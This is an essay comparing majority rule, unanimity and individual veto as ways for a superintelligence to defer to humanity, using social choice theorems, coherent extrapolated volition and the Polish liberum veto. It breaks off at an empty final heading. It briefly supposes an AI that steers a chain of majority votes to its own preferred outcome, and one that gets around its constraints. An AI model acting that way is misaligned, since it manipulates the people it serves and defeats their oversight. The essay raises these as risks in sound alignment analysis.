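# Majority Rule, Unanimity and Individual Veto as Rules for a Superintelligence That Defers to Humanity

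## The three rules and the question they answer

A deference rule is a procedure that turns the wishes of many people into permission, instruction or prohibition for an artificial intelligence. Deference rules are part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. They matter most for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task, including planning and persuasion. A superintelligence defers to people if their choices or wishes settle what it does, even when it judges otherwise. AI company leaders openly disagree about whether people should keep that much say, as Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. An AI that defers to one person only has to understand that person, but one that defers to humanity also needs a way to handle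 disagreement, since billions of people want things that cannot all happen.

The simplest natural readings of "do what humanity wants" are majority rule, a unanimity rule and an individual veto, and they can lead to quite different actions. Under majority rule the AI does what more people favour than oppose. Under a unanimity rule it acts only if nobody objects or, in a close variant, only if nobody ends up worse off. Under an individual veto each person can stop the AI from doing certain things to them, whatever the others want.

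### Single tasks and long-run action

How often a deference rule comes into play depends on the kind of AI. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out a series of human orders, each requiring only a bounded amount of effort. If ordered to cure cancer, it would do so and stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may lie far in the future. The question of who may give orders and who may object comes up at every task for a genie, whereas a sovereign's designers answer it once and the AI applies their answer to many choices that nobody brings to it.

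The line between genies and sovereigns is thin, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A genie may try to follow the intention behind an order rather than its exact words, either kind may describe its plan before acting, and each could more or less imitate the other. Waiting for orders is also slow. In the discussion under the Arbital entry, one commenter proposes a genie that consults a human only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have said, because asking about every longer-term decision would soon become impractical. The reply is that limited tasks may be far easier to get right than predictions of everything people want. But an AI that works mostly from predictions has moved a long way towards acting alone, so it needs a deference rule as much as a sovereign does.

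### Stated and extrapolated wishes

A stated wish is what a person asks for or votes for. An extrapolated wish is what the AI estimates that person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Fred's stated wish is for box A, but his extrapolated wish is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

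In that case the extrapolation corrects a single fact, and Fred would agree as soon as he looked. But suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would look back on the killing with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wish does not include the murder. This extrapolation changes Fred's motives as well as his information, and the present Fred may object to it.

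Yudkowsky thinks people should respect such a protest from another person once that person has heard the argument, because people are bad at extrapolating others' wishes and too fond of running others' lives. He is less sure that an AI should also hold back. If a genie warns Fred that his wish is deadly, is told to stop arguing and then grants the wish, it has not helped him. So an AI that follows stated wishes will carry out some disasters on request, while one that follows extrapolated wishes may do things that everyone alive is telling it not to do.

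In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would model individual minds and estimate what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would act where these wishes converge, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where the wishes diverge, it would leave the options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement, gives the example that nearly everyone might want the AI to stop a rival machine from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should not meddle with those. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure. Its first job is to work out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

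*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that a shared core underlies the cultural variety in human ethics. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that an AI should look past people's present choices, but objects that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) works only if the whole problem of extrapolation has already been solved. If there is no shared core, even perfectly informed people will disagree, and much will depend on how the AI handles that disagreement.

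### Why "do what humanity wants" is incomplete

Social choice theory studies how to combine many individuals' preferences into one decision, and some researchers have proposed using it to align AI with people who disagree. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, reports the objection that the theory seems unable to settle whose wishes count (standing), how to find out what those wishes are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Researchers can use it to compare methods of combining wishes and prove results about them, but someone still has to choose a method. Better prediction of what people would want on reflection helps with measurement but not with aggregation. Gabriel notes that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) may also need a collective decision of this kind.

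CEV does contain a rule for combining people's wishes. Yudkowsky writes that coherence "is not a simple question of a majority vote", and that a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. This rule weights votes by strength, and another designer might have chosen differently. Arbital presents a sceptic who objects that any method of combining wishes is just the builder's own choice, and answers that some choices are still much less self-serving than others. Yudkowsky had already granted the sceptic's underlying point in 2004: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

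Even simply helping people requires a rule for when they want different things. In an Arbital example, two people ask for juice, but you can bring only one kind. You should bring one that both like, if it exists. Otherwise, you look for one that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their preference. This rule seeks unanimity and falls back on a lottery. With three people, it must also settle whether two can outvote the third.

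Yudkowsky considered having the AI act on each person's wishes separately instead, so that nobody would risk a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He rejected this as a starting point because a collective procedure can later decide to leave individuals alone, whereas an individual procedure cannot revise its own ground rules, including who counts as an individual. This argument depends on the majority being willing to give the power back. Yudkowsky also concedes that if libertarianism is correct, it was wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion.

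### The rules defined

All three rules need a default, which is what happens if a proposal is not adopted. Many sources call it the baseline or the status quo. In the simplest case, the default is that the AI does nothing.

Under majority rule, the AI adopts one option over another if more people prefer it than oppose it, ignoring those who are indifferent. With several options, the natural choice is the one that beats each of the others in a pairwise vote, if there is one. A solid majority is a majority whose members agree on everything and so win every vote.

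Under the unanimity rule, the AI adopts a proposal only if nobody objects. A related rule requires a proposal to be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves at least one person better off than under the default, in their own view, and nobody worse off. The two rules usually give the same result, but they differ when someone refuses a change that would benefit them or accepts a loss for the sake of others.

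An individual veto is one person's power to block an action. If everyone can veto any action, this amounts to the unanimity rule. The more interesting version covers only self-regarding effects, which are effects on a person's own body, mind, home or way of life, not their disapproval of what others do.

Majority rule selects an option, while a veto only removes options. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for what they call societal consent, which take everyone's attitudes and return the set of acceptable options. Like a veto, these rules don't select an option. The set may contain every option, a few or none, and the choice among them comes later.

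### The ten-person example

Ten people share a world with a superintelligence that can carry out one of three proposals or do nothing. Six of the people (M) have identical interests, as do three others (N), and the last person (H) is a group of one. The table gives the value of each outcome to each member of a group, relative to the default.

| Outcome | Each of M (6 people) | Each of N (3 people) | H (1 person) | Total |
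|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | +10 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| B | +4 | +4 | −1 | +35 |
| C | +3 | +3 | +1 | +28 |

Majority rule selects A. A beats the default by six votes to three, with H indifferent. It beats B by seven to three, because H prefers 0 to −1, and it beats C by six to four. M's six members are a majority and all prefer A, so the preferences of N and H can't change the result. The size of N's loss can't change it either, since the votes would be the same if each member of N lost 3,000. Majority rule doesn't use the totals in the last column, which rest on the strong assumption that one person's gain is comparable with another's loss.

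The unanimity rule selects C. All three members of N object to A, and H objects to B. C leaves nobody below zero, making it the only Pareto improvement. Nine of the ten prefer B, which would bring them 36 in total, but H's loss of 1 is enough to block it.

Whether someone can use the veto depends on what their loss consists of, not only on the numbers. Say that A requires clearing the land where the three members of N live. Their loss is then self-regarding, and any one of them can block A. If B's new machinery would hum all night beside H's house, H can block B as well, and only C remains. If H merely dislikes the way the neighbours will live once they have B, H cannot block it. B and C then both remain, and the AI needs another rule to choose between them. A majority vote would pick B, nine to one.

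The threshold rule of Dong and colleagues shows the same spread. It grants consent to every option that at least a fixed share of people approve. Suppose that each person approves whatever leaves them no worse off than the default. Then A has seven approvals (including H's), B has nine and C has ten. With everyone's wishes unchanged, a threshold of one half admits all three proposals, a threshold of 80% admits B and C, and a threshold of 100% admits only C.

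### Two differences from ordinary politics

Among ten real people, A might never happen, because three neighbours who each stand to lose 30 would resist. If overcoming their resistance took more than 6 from each of the six members of M, A would be worth less to them than B, and they would settle for B out of self-interest. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that an arrangement keeps working only while people accept it. Once they see it as illegitimate, they resist it, get round it or withdraw.

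A superintelligence may be able to impose an outcome without effort or resistance. M would then get A without giving anything up, and N could no longer protect itself by making trouble, so only the deference rule could protect it. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that an AI could ever have this much power, because the people and other AIs around it would keep adapting to it. Such power is probably best treated as a limiting case, but a minority's bargaining power shrinks well before an AI reaches that point.

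The AI may also know people's real preferences without asking. Governments have to rely on votes, surveys and behaviour, all of which people can use to mislead. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works from a complete readout of a person's brain-state, or from an approximate model of their mind. Such an AI could tell whether H's complaint about B concerns the noise or the neighbours. The limited veto depends on that distinction, which a ballot would not reveal. The AI could also detect a false complaint, and it could act on everyone's wishes without holding a vote.

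Such knowledge has limits even for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable because it depends on chance or on decisions the person has not yet made. Trivedi and colleagues point out that predictions can also change what they predict. A published election forecast can alter who votes. Similarly, an AI that acts on H's predicted wishes may find that H, having watched it act, now wants something else.

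## Majority rule

In the ten-person example, majority rule selects proposal A despite the heavy loss to N. Majority rule is still the usual way for a large group to settle a disagreement, and several theorems support it. But a vote among 8 billion people, with a superintelligence carrying out the result, meets only some of the theorems' premises.

### Equal treatment of voters and options

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered votes between two options and set four conditions for a fair rule:

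- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: a change of votes towards one option never hurts that option, and it breaks a tie in its favour.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions, so choosing any other rule means giving up at least one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives examples. Unequal voting weights violate anonymity. A two-thirds requirement for change violates neutrality, because the default then wins with little more than a third of the votes. Favoring the default can be reasonable, as when a jury presumes a defendant innocent.

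These conditions can apply to an AI as well as to a ballot. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating deployed AI systems as functions from people's preferences to outcomes and judging them by the standards of social choice theory. A superintelligence could easily satisfy universal domain, and it could satisfy anonymity once someone had settled who counts as a voter. Positive responsiveness is harder to satisfy, because one person can tip a tie. If the AI infers people's wishes without a ballot and misreads one person in 100,000, it misreads 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people, which is enough to reverse a close result.

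Neutrality is the most doubtful premise because it bars the AI from considering what the options are. The AI must treat clearing N's land the same as leaving it alone, and an irreversible action the same as waiting. A designer who wants to require more support for irreversible actions, or to keep some matters out of the vote altogether, has to give up neutrality.

May's proof also covers only two options, while a superintelligence would have a great many. Dasgupta and Maskin extend the result to more than two. Their conditions include anonymity, neutrality and strategy-proofness (voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences). They show that majority rule is the only rule that meets their conditions in every case where some rule can. Sometimes no rule can, because majority preferences may form a cycle.

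### The chance of being on the losing side

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. A member loses when the group rejects a policy they want or imposes one they oppose. Rae assumed that members vote independently, that each is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, and that all losses are equally bad. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that under these assumptions majority rule gives each member a lower chance of losing than any other rule.

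In a committee of five, you get your way under majority rule whenever at least two of the other four agree with you, which happens in 11 cases out of 16. If change requires four votes, you get your way in an average of 10 cases out of 16. If it requires all five, the average falls to 8.5, barely better than a coin toss.

If 8 billion people each voted by tossing a fair coin, majority rule would give each person the result they voted for with a probability less than five in a million above one half. Real opinions aren't coin tosses, and when 60% of people want something, majority rule satisfies 60%. Whatever the split, it leaves the fewest people on the losing side.

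Counting losers makes sense if they all lose about the same amount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the rule with the highest total benefit weights each person's vote in proportion to their stake. In the vote between A and the default, M's members have 60 at stake in total and N's have 90, so such a rule would keep the default.

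The assumption of equal chances also fails if some people always vote together. Rae notes that three members of the committee of five can do better by settling each issue among themselves and then voting as a block. Each of them then gets their way in 12 of 16 cases. The two outsiders drop to 8, and they would do worse still if their wishes usually conflicted with the block's. Rae also accepts that a conservative would mind an unwanted change more than an unwanted delay. When a superintelligence could make permanent changes, many people who are not conservatives would feel the same way.

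### The chance of being right

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a different argument in 1785, now known as his jury theorem. Suppose a question has a correct answer, and each voter, judging independently of the others, is more likely than not to find it. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

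If three jurors are each independently right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such jurors, it is right about 98% of the time. With 8 billion voters, the majority is right about 96% of the time if each voter is right 50.001% of the time, but only about 4% of the time if each is right 49.999% of the time.

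Independence is the harder condition to meet. If all 8 billion people took their opinions from the same three advisers, each right 60% of the time, the world's majority would be right 64.8% of the time, the same rate as the three jurors. If everyone consulted the same superintelligence, the whole world would have a single adviser, and a vote could do little to check its judgement, especially if it were good at persuasion.

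The theorem also assumes that the question being voted on has a correct answer. If it does, a superintelligence probably knows the answer better than the voters do, so it has little reason to poll them. But M and N can agree on every fact about A and still disagree about whether to choose it, because A is good for M and bad for N. If moral questions have correct answers, an AI might poll people's extrapolated wishes to find them. But the same AI would have estimated all of those wishes, so an error in its method could affect every vote.

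### Cycles and control of the agenda

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose Ann ranks a park first, a school second and a road third. Ben ranks the school first, the road second and the park third, and Cal ranks the road first, the park second and the school third. A majority then prefers the park to the school (Ann and Cal), the school to the road (Ann and Ben), and the road to the park (Ben and Cal). Each option loses to another, so an AI that waits for an option that beats all the others will not find one.

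It is uncertain how often cycles would occur. If every possible ranking were equally common, they would become more likely as the numbers of voters and options grew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Cycles can't occur when the options lie along one line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, as may be true of tax rates. The median voter's favourite then wins. But a superintelligence would choose among whole futures that differ in thousands of ways, and those are unlikely to fit on one line.

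*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that when options vary along many dimensions, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. The chain can even end at an option that everyone likes less than the starting point. The table shows such a chain for three people who each care only about their own share of some good.

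| Vote | Ann | Ben | Cal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| First change | 5 | 5 | 0 | Ann, Ben |
| Second change | 0 | 6 | 1 | Ben, Cal |
| Third change | 1 | 0 | 2 | Ann, Cal |

All three voters now have less than they started with, although a majority approved each step. They would vote unanimously to return to where they started if anyone proposed it, so the outcome depends on who chooses the proposals and when the voting stops.

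Feld, Grofman and Miller show that an agenda-setter can move a vote towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it, and that plausible procedures will probably end near the centre. But a superintelligence that knew everyone's preferences could calculate a sequence of votes away from the centre that no human chair would find. If it also chose the proposals, it could obey the majority at every step and still reach the outcome it wanted. An obvious safeguard is to let anyone add a proposal at any time, since an extreme result lasts only while more popular alternatives stay off the ballot.

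McKelvey's proof assumes that no two people's preferences coincide, even over a small range of options. A solid majority, whose members agree on everything, violates that assumption. Because they agree, majority voting doesn't cycle, but they also have no need to compromise with anyone else.

### Tyranny of the majority

James Madison, in *Federalist 10* (1787), defined a faction as a group whose shared passion or interest runs against other citizens' rights or the good of the whole community. He argued that majority rule defeats a faction with fewer than half the votes but lets a larger one sacrifice other people's rights by lawful means. When creditors and debtors vote on a law about debt, for example, the larger side judges its own case. Madison didn't trust morality or religion to restrain a majority faction.

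Madison's remedy was a large republic. It contains many interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression. If it does, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together, and people who know their plan is unjust tend to distrust one another. Humanity as a whole is the largest possible republic, so a majority should be least likely to share such a motive there. But a superintelligence that infers people's wishes removes the difficulty of acting together, because it counts the wishes itself and the members of M never have to meet or admit to anyone what they want.

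In *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville asked where a wronged American could turn for help. Public opinion, the legislature, the executive, the army and the jury all answered to the majority or consisted of it. Parties accepted this because each hoped to be in the majority one day. But some minorities have no such hope. An aristocracy, for example, could win over a majority only by giving up the privileges in dispute. Tocqueville didn't find abuses frequent in America, but he credited this to the country's circumstances and manners more than its laws, and a superintelligence could change the circumstances very quickly.

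The English philosopher John Stuart Mill reviewed the book in 1840. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reports in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) that Mill's one criticism was that talk of a "tyranny of the majority" would help conservatives resist progressive laws. Mill still took the danger of majority tyranny seriously, and later argued that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others.

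### The solid 51%

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a powerful AI that consults the extrapolated wishes of billions of people and must adopt any option that beats every other in a one-to-one vote. He supposes that a solid majority of 51% think it would be "sort of nice", other things being equal, if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any plan that includes the harm then beats the same plan without it by 51 to 49, so the AI inflicts the harm.

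This can happen even if the majority's preferences are weak. Allowing lotteries over outcomes doesn't help, because the majority would choose the lottery that always gives it what it wants.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether solid majorities are realistic. Self-interest alone rarely produces one. In the ten-person example, N could offer two members of M 8 each to support C instead of A. Those two would each end up with 11 instead of 10, and C would beat A by six votes to four. Each member of N would pay a little over 5 to avoid a loss of 30. The rest of M might make a counter-offer, and the negotiations might never settle, but N would have some bargaining power.

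A majority that wants to harm a minority out of shared religious or ethnic hostility is harder to buy off, and may refuse every offer. Cederborg suggests that extrapolation makes solid majorities a more serious concern, especially if many people value having the same values as the majority. To break the majority against it, a 49% minority would have to win over a little more than 1% of people, while a 1% minority that everyone else dislikes would have to win over nearly half of the world.

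### What restrains majorities today

Courts can strike down a majority's laws, but their rulings work because officials and police obey them. A superintelligence that carried out policy and answered only to the majority would not have to obey a court. Courts would restrain the majority only if the AI's designers had built obedience to them into the deference rule.

Repression also costs money, gets people killed, and depends on many people's cooperation. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and clerks may lose files. Cederborg points out that a narrow majority with only a weak wish to persecute a minority won't vote for a policy that leads to civil war. A superintelligence may need no soldiers or clerks, and even one without complete control could make repression easy enough for a mild preference to become policy.

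Cederborg considers restoring the risk by having each person's representatives bargain on the assumption that a random draw will settle the vote. The 51% would then drop its plan at once, because it would face a large chance of getting whatever the 49% chose. However, this change also gives extra bargaining power to people who want to hurt others, and that power increases with the amount of harm they want.

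Majority rule has the best chance of lasting when coalitions shift, because it then depends least on force. The winners of one vote know that the losers can join some of them to win a later one. This works as long as there is a next vote and the losers can still take part in it. A majority that controlled a superintelligence might need to win only once, if it used that victory to take away the minority's vote or do something irreversible.

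### Whether majority rule protects minorities

Waldron defends majority voting against the charge of tyranny, mainly to argue that elected legislatures, rather than courts, should have the last word on rights. A citizen who loses a vote may ask why the other side's view should prevail. Waldron answers that majority voting favours neither outcome in advance and gives each opinion as much weight as is compatible with equal weight for all. Courts cannot give a better answer, he argues, because judges who disagree also decide by majority vote.

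Waldron also distinguishes two kinds of minority that people tend to confuse when they talk about tyranny. The decisional minority is the people who voted for the losing side, and the topical minority is the people whose rights are at stake. Losing a vote isn't oppression in itself. Tyranny of the majority occurs when the two groups coincide and the decision wrongs them. On abortion, for instance, they don't coincide, because there are many women and many men on each side.

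Waldron limits the argument to societies with sound democratic institutions where most people care about rights, including other people's. It doesn't cover minorities that face entrenched hostility and share too few interests with others to build alliances. N is in roughly that position, since its three members are both the people who lose their land and the people who oppose A. Cederborg's 49% are certainly in that position. So Waldron and Cederborg can both be right, and their disagreement is about how much of humanity's conflict is good-faith dispute over rights and how much is hostility, both of which are common.

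Waldron also accepts a limit that applies even in good conditions. If an overcrowded lifeboat must lose one passenger, the passengers can fairly vote between general rules, such as drawing straws or sending the oldest, but it would be wrong for them to vote on who goes overboard. An AI could likewise consult the majority about general rules but never about whom to harm. But a general rule can still single people out. Everyone in the boat knows who the oldest is, and M could easily draft a general rule about land use that cleared only N's land.

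Majority rule also has a formal defence that doesn't rely on goodwill. Suppose you don't know which group you will belong to, and you want to avoid being stuck with an outcome you can't overturn. Overturning an outcome takes a coalition as large as the rule requires, so a higher requirement leaves more outcomes that you can't overturn. A bare majority is the lowest requirement that never lets two opposite proposals both pass, so it gives you the best guarantee against being stuck.

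A higher vote requirement can even take influence away from the minority it is supposed to protect. For example, if eight voters form groups of three, three and two, and five votes are needed, any two groups can win together, so the larger groups have to take the smallest seriously. If six votes are needed, the two larger groups must both agree, and the smallest can't affect the outcome. Similarly, opponents of civil rights laws in the United States used the Senate's supermajority rules to delay them.

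Permanent minorities get little from this guarantee. If A is already in force, N needs six votes to reverse it and has only four, counting H. Neither majority rule nor a higher threshold helps N in that case. If A is still a proposal, a threshold of seven votes would stop it. A high threshold therefore protects a minority that is safe when the superintelligence arrives, but it keeps an already oppressed minority in that position.

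### Rights that no majority can override

A natural fix is to let the majority decide everything except a list of protected matters. As with the individual veto, if the list included a right to one's home, the majority would choose B, and if it also included a right to quiet, only C would remain. The outcome therefore depends on the list as much as on the votes.

Whoever writes the list, there is a drawback. A majority can leave out whatever it plans to do, and if it can amend the list later, the protection lasts only as long as the majority wants it to. The AI's designers would be settling humanity's disputes about rights without having been chosen by anyone. A large supermajority could fix the list at the outset, but this would bind people not yet born. Waldron objects that binding oneself in advance makes sense as a protection against panic or weakness of will, but not against an honest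 change of mind about what a right means.

People would also dispute what the listed rights mean, so somebody has to interpret them. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies to Waldron that the case for judicial review needn't depend on courts being wiser than legislatures. He argues that both should be able to veto laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. A superintelligence following this design would act only when the majority wants something and a separate human body agrees that it breaches no right. This catches more violations than either check alone, but it also blocks more good actions, including some that a minority needs.

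These objections are weakest against a short list. People disagree about what privacy requires, but few would defend a right to torture neighbours for mild amusement. A ban on that would stop Cederborg's majority from getting exactly what it asked for. But Cederborg expects a clever AI to be good at getting around constraints, so the 49% would still have reason to fear any AI that wanted to hurt them, whatever the list prohibited.

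## Unanimity and acting only on Pareto improvements

Under majority rule, M's six members get proposal A, which leaves N worse off. If any single person could stop a proposal, N would be safe, and so would every other minority, even a minority of one. But many good proposals would also fail, and among billions of people, possibly none would pass.

### Agreement, silence and harm

People often treat "everyone agrees", "nobody objects" and "nobody is worse off" as the same condition, but they would give an AI different permissions.

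If everyone has to say yes, a literal version of the condition blocks every proposal, because infants, people in comas and people who have never heard of the AI can't say yes. If it is enough that nobody objects, silence counts as permission. People then need to hear about a proposal and have time to respond, because the AI could otherwise avoid objections by keeping its plans secret. If it is enough that nobody ends up worse off, the AI doesn't have to ask anyone, but it has to judge each person's gains and losses as that person would.

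Suppose H distrusts the AI and so turns down C, which would leave H better off by 1. The unanimity rule blocks C, but the Pareto condition allows it unless the AI counts H's distress at being ignored as a loss.

People also vote no for different reasons. Someone who doubts that B's machinery will work disagrees about a fact, while H, who would have to sleep beside it, has a complaint. Under a plain unanimity rule, either of them can block B. One alternative is to let people vote yes, no or veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. This protects the smallest minority as well as unanimity does, and it pools people's information at least as well as a majority vote, because doubters can vote no without blocking the proposal.

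### Wicksell's case for near-unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic case for near-unanimity in an 1896 essay, translated into English as *A New Principle of Just Taxation*. Parliaments usually decide what to spend separately from whom to tax. Wicksell wanted them to vote on both together, so that a plan for a bridge would list who would pay what. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) quotes his central argument. If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of sharing the cost will leave every party better off, so they can all approve it. If nobody can find such a way, the project wasn't worth its cost.

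This works well in the ten-person example if people can compensate one another. N loses more from A than M gains, so M couldn't fully compensate N. But if each of the nine people who gain from B gives H 0.25, they each end up with 3.75 and H ends up with 1.25. Everyone prefers that to C, so B, which has the largest total gain, can pass unanimously.

Wicksell wanted nobody to pay more for a public service than they thought it was worth, as in an ordinary purchase. He expected the state to do more under this rule, because people would stop fighting useful projects once they were sure they wouldn't pay too large a share. But he also worried that minorities might use a veto to obstruct. According to *Wicksell, Knut*, a reference entry, he thought full unanimity would make agreements too difficult to reach and settled for a majority of about three quarters or seven eighths.

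In the ten-person example, either share would allow B and block A. Among 8.3 billion people, however, a seven-eighths majority can overrule a billion.

### Buchanan and Tullock's two cost curves

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this trade-off into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of later votes they will be on. This person expects two kinds of cost, both of which depend on how many members must agree before the group acts.

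External costs are the losses a person expects from other people's decisions. They are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. If anyone in a town could order street repairs at public expense, people would all order repairs to their own streets, and the town would spend far too much on roads. The more people have to agree, the less likely a decision is to hurt you. When everyone has to agree, you can block any decision that would hurt you, so Buchanan and Tullock put the external cost at zero.

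Decision costs are the time and effort that people spend reaching agreement. If a group needs the consent of only some members, it can replace anyone who asks for too much. It can't do this when the rule is close to unanimity, so each person has a reason to hold out for a better deal, and decision costs rise steeply. Buchanan and Tullock thought these costs might approach infinity in a large group.

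The best rule has the lowest sum of the two costs. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a group of ten.

| Members who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Sum | Sum if decisions cost a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 16.4 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 6 |

The best rule here requires eight out of ten people to agree. The requirement rises to nine if decision costs are a tenth as large, and to ten if they are zero. Making external costs ten times larger also raises it to nine, because only the ratio between the two kinds of cost matters.

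A superintelligence would probably lower decision costs, because it could survey billions of people and search for compromises very quickly, although speed alone wouldn't stop people from holding out. It would probably also raise external costs, because it could do far more damage than a town council. Both changes favour a stricter rule. Buchanan and Tullock recommended something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away a person's property or rights. In their example, a town that wants to change the permitted use of a plot of land may need the agreement of nearly all the neighbouring owners.

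In the following chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that only general agreement can confirm that a change benefits everyone, but that people may still have good reason to make everyday decisions by majority, and might even agree unanimously in advance to do so. A superintelligence following this approach would ask for unanimity only once, on the choice of deference rule. That would avoid bargaining over every action, but a single refusal among 8.3 billion people would still block that choice.

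### One objector in a billion

Suppose each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of everyone else. With 8.3 billion people, the chance that nobody objects is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,300,000,000, or about 0.025%. On average, about eight people would object. For an even chance that nobody objects, each person's chance of objecting would have to be about one in 12 billion.

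*The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae 1975) gives the general formula. If each of n citizens has an independent chance p of being harmed, the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. If p is 1%, the chance is 0.004% in a town of 1,000.

People who share a religion or a livelihood tend to object together, so real objections aren't independent, and this makes unanimity easier to reach. If humanity consisted of 8.3 million blocs of 1,000 people who always agreed, and each bloc had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance of no objection would be about 99%. But one in a billion is an extremely low rate, and if each bloc had a one-in-a-million chance, the result would be 0.025% again.

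The same arithmetic applies to the Pareto condition, with p as the chance that a proposal leaves a given person worse off. Even a free cure for cancer would leave some cancer specialists worse off unless someone compensated them.

### The Polish liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, long used a version of this rule, making decisions by general consent. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto*, argues that general consent didn't originally mean that one member could wreck a session, and notes that the great majority of Sejms before 1652 ended successfully. Members sought compromises, put off disputes until the next Sejm, or passed laws that bound only the districts whose envoys had accepted them.

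On 9 March 1652 Władysław Siciński, an envoy to the Sejm, protested against extending the session and left. Choińska-Mika, in *Liberum veto i polski parlamentaryzm*, reports that the others didn't notice straight away. In 1669 a veto broke up a Sejm before it had finished its work, and in 1688 one did so before proceedings had begun. The practice became known as the liberum veto, Latin for "free veto". Because the laws of a session counted as a single whole, one objection also cancelled everything the session had already passed.

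Lukowski (1985), in *Towards Partition*, counts 37 Sejms between 1697 and 1762, of which only 12 passed any laws. Members formally used the veto in 16, and filibusters or procedural difficulties defeated the other nine. From 1573 to 1763, about 150 Sejms met and 53 passed nothing, 32 of them because of the veto. Russia and Prussia bribed envoys to block reforms that would have strengthened the state. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto, but within four years the Commonwealth's neighbours had divided up its remaining territory.

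Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the veto. Mindaugas Šapoka, in *Liberum veto*, doubts that abolishing it earlier would have saved the state. Local assemblies took over some of the Sejm's work, and an envoy could not sustain an objection without powerful backers. Robert Frost, in *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?*, considers the veto no more absurd than the filibuster in the US Congress.

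The Sejm also had ways around the veto. Members could pretend not to hear an envoy from an unimportant district, or hold a "confederated" session, which decided by majority. A superintelligence that followed a unanimity rule exactly would count every objection, whoever made it, and could switch to majority voting in an emergency only if its designers had allowed for that. Objectors would be better protected than they were in the Sejm, but people who need a proposal to pass would be worse off.

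### Harm from doing nothing

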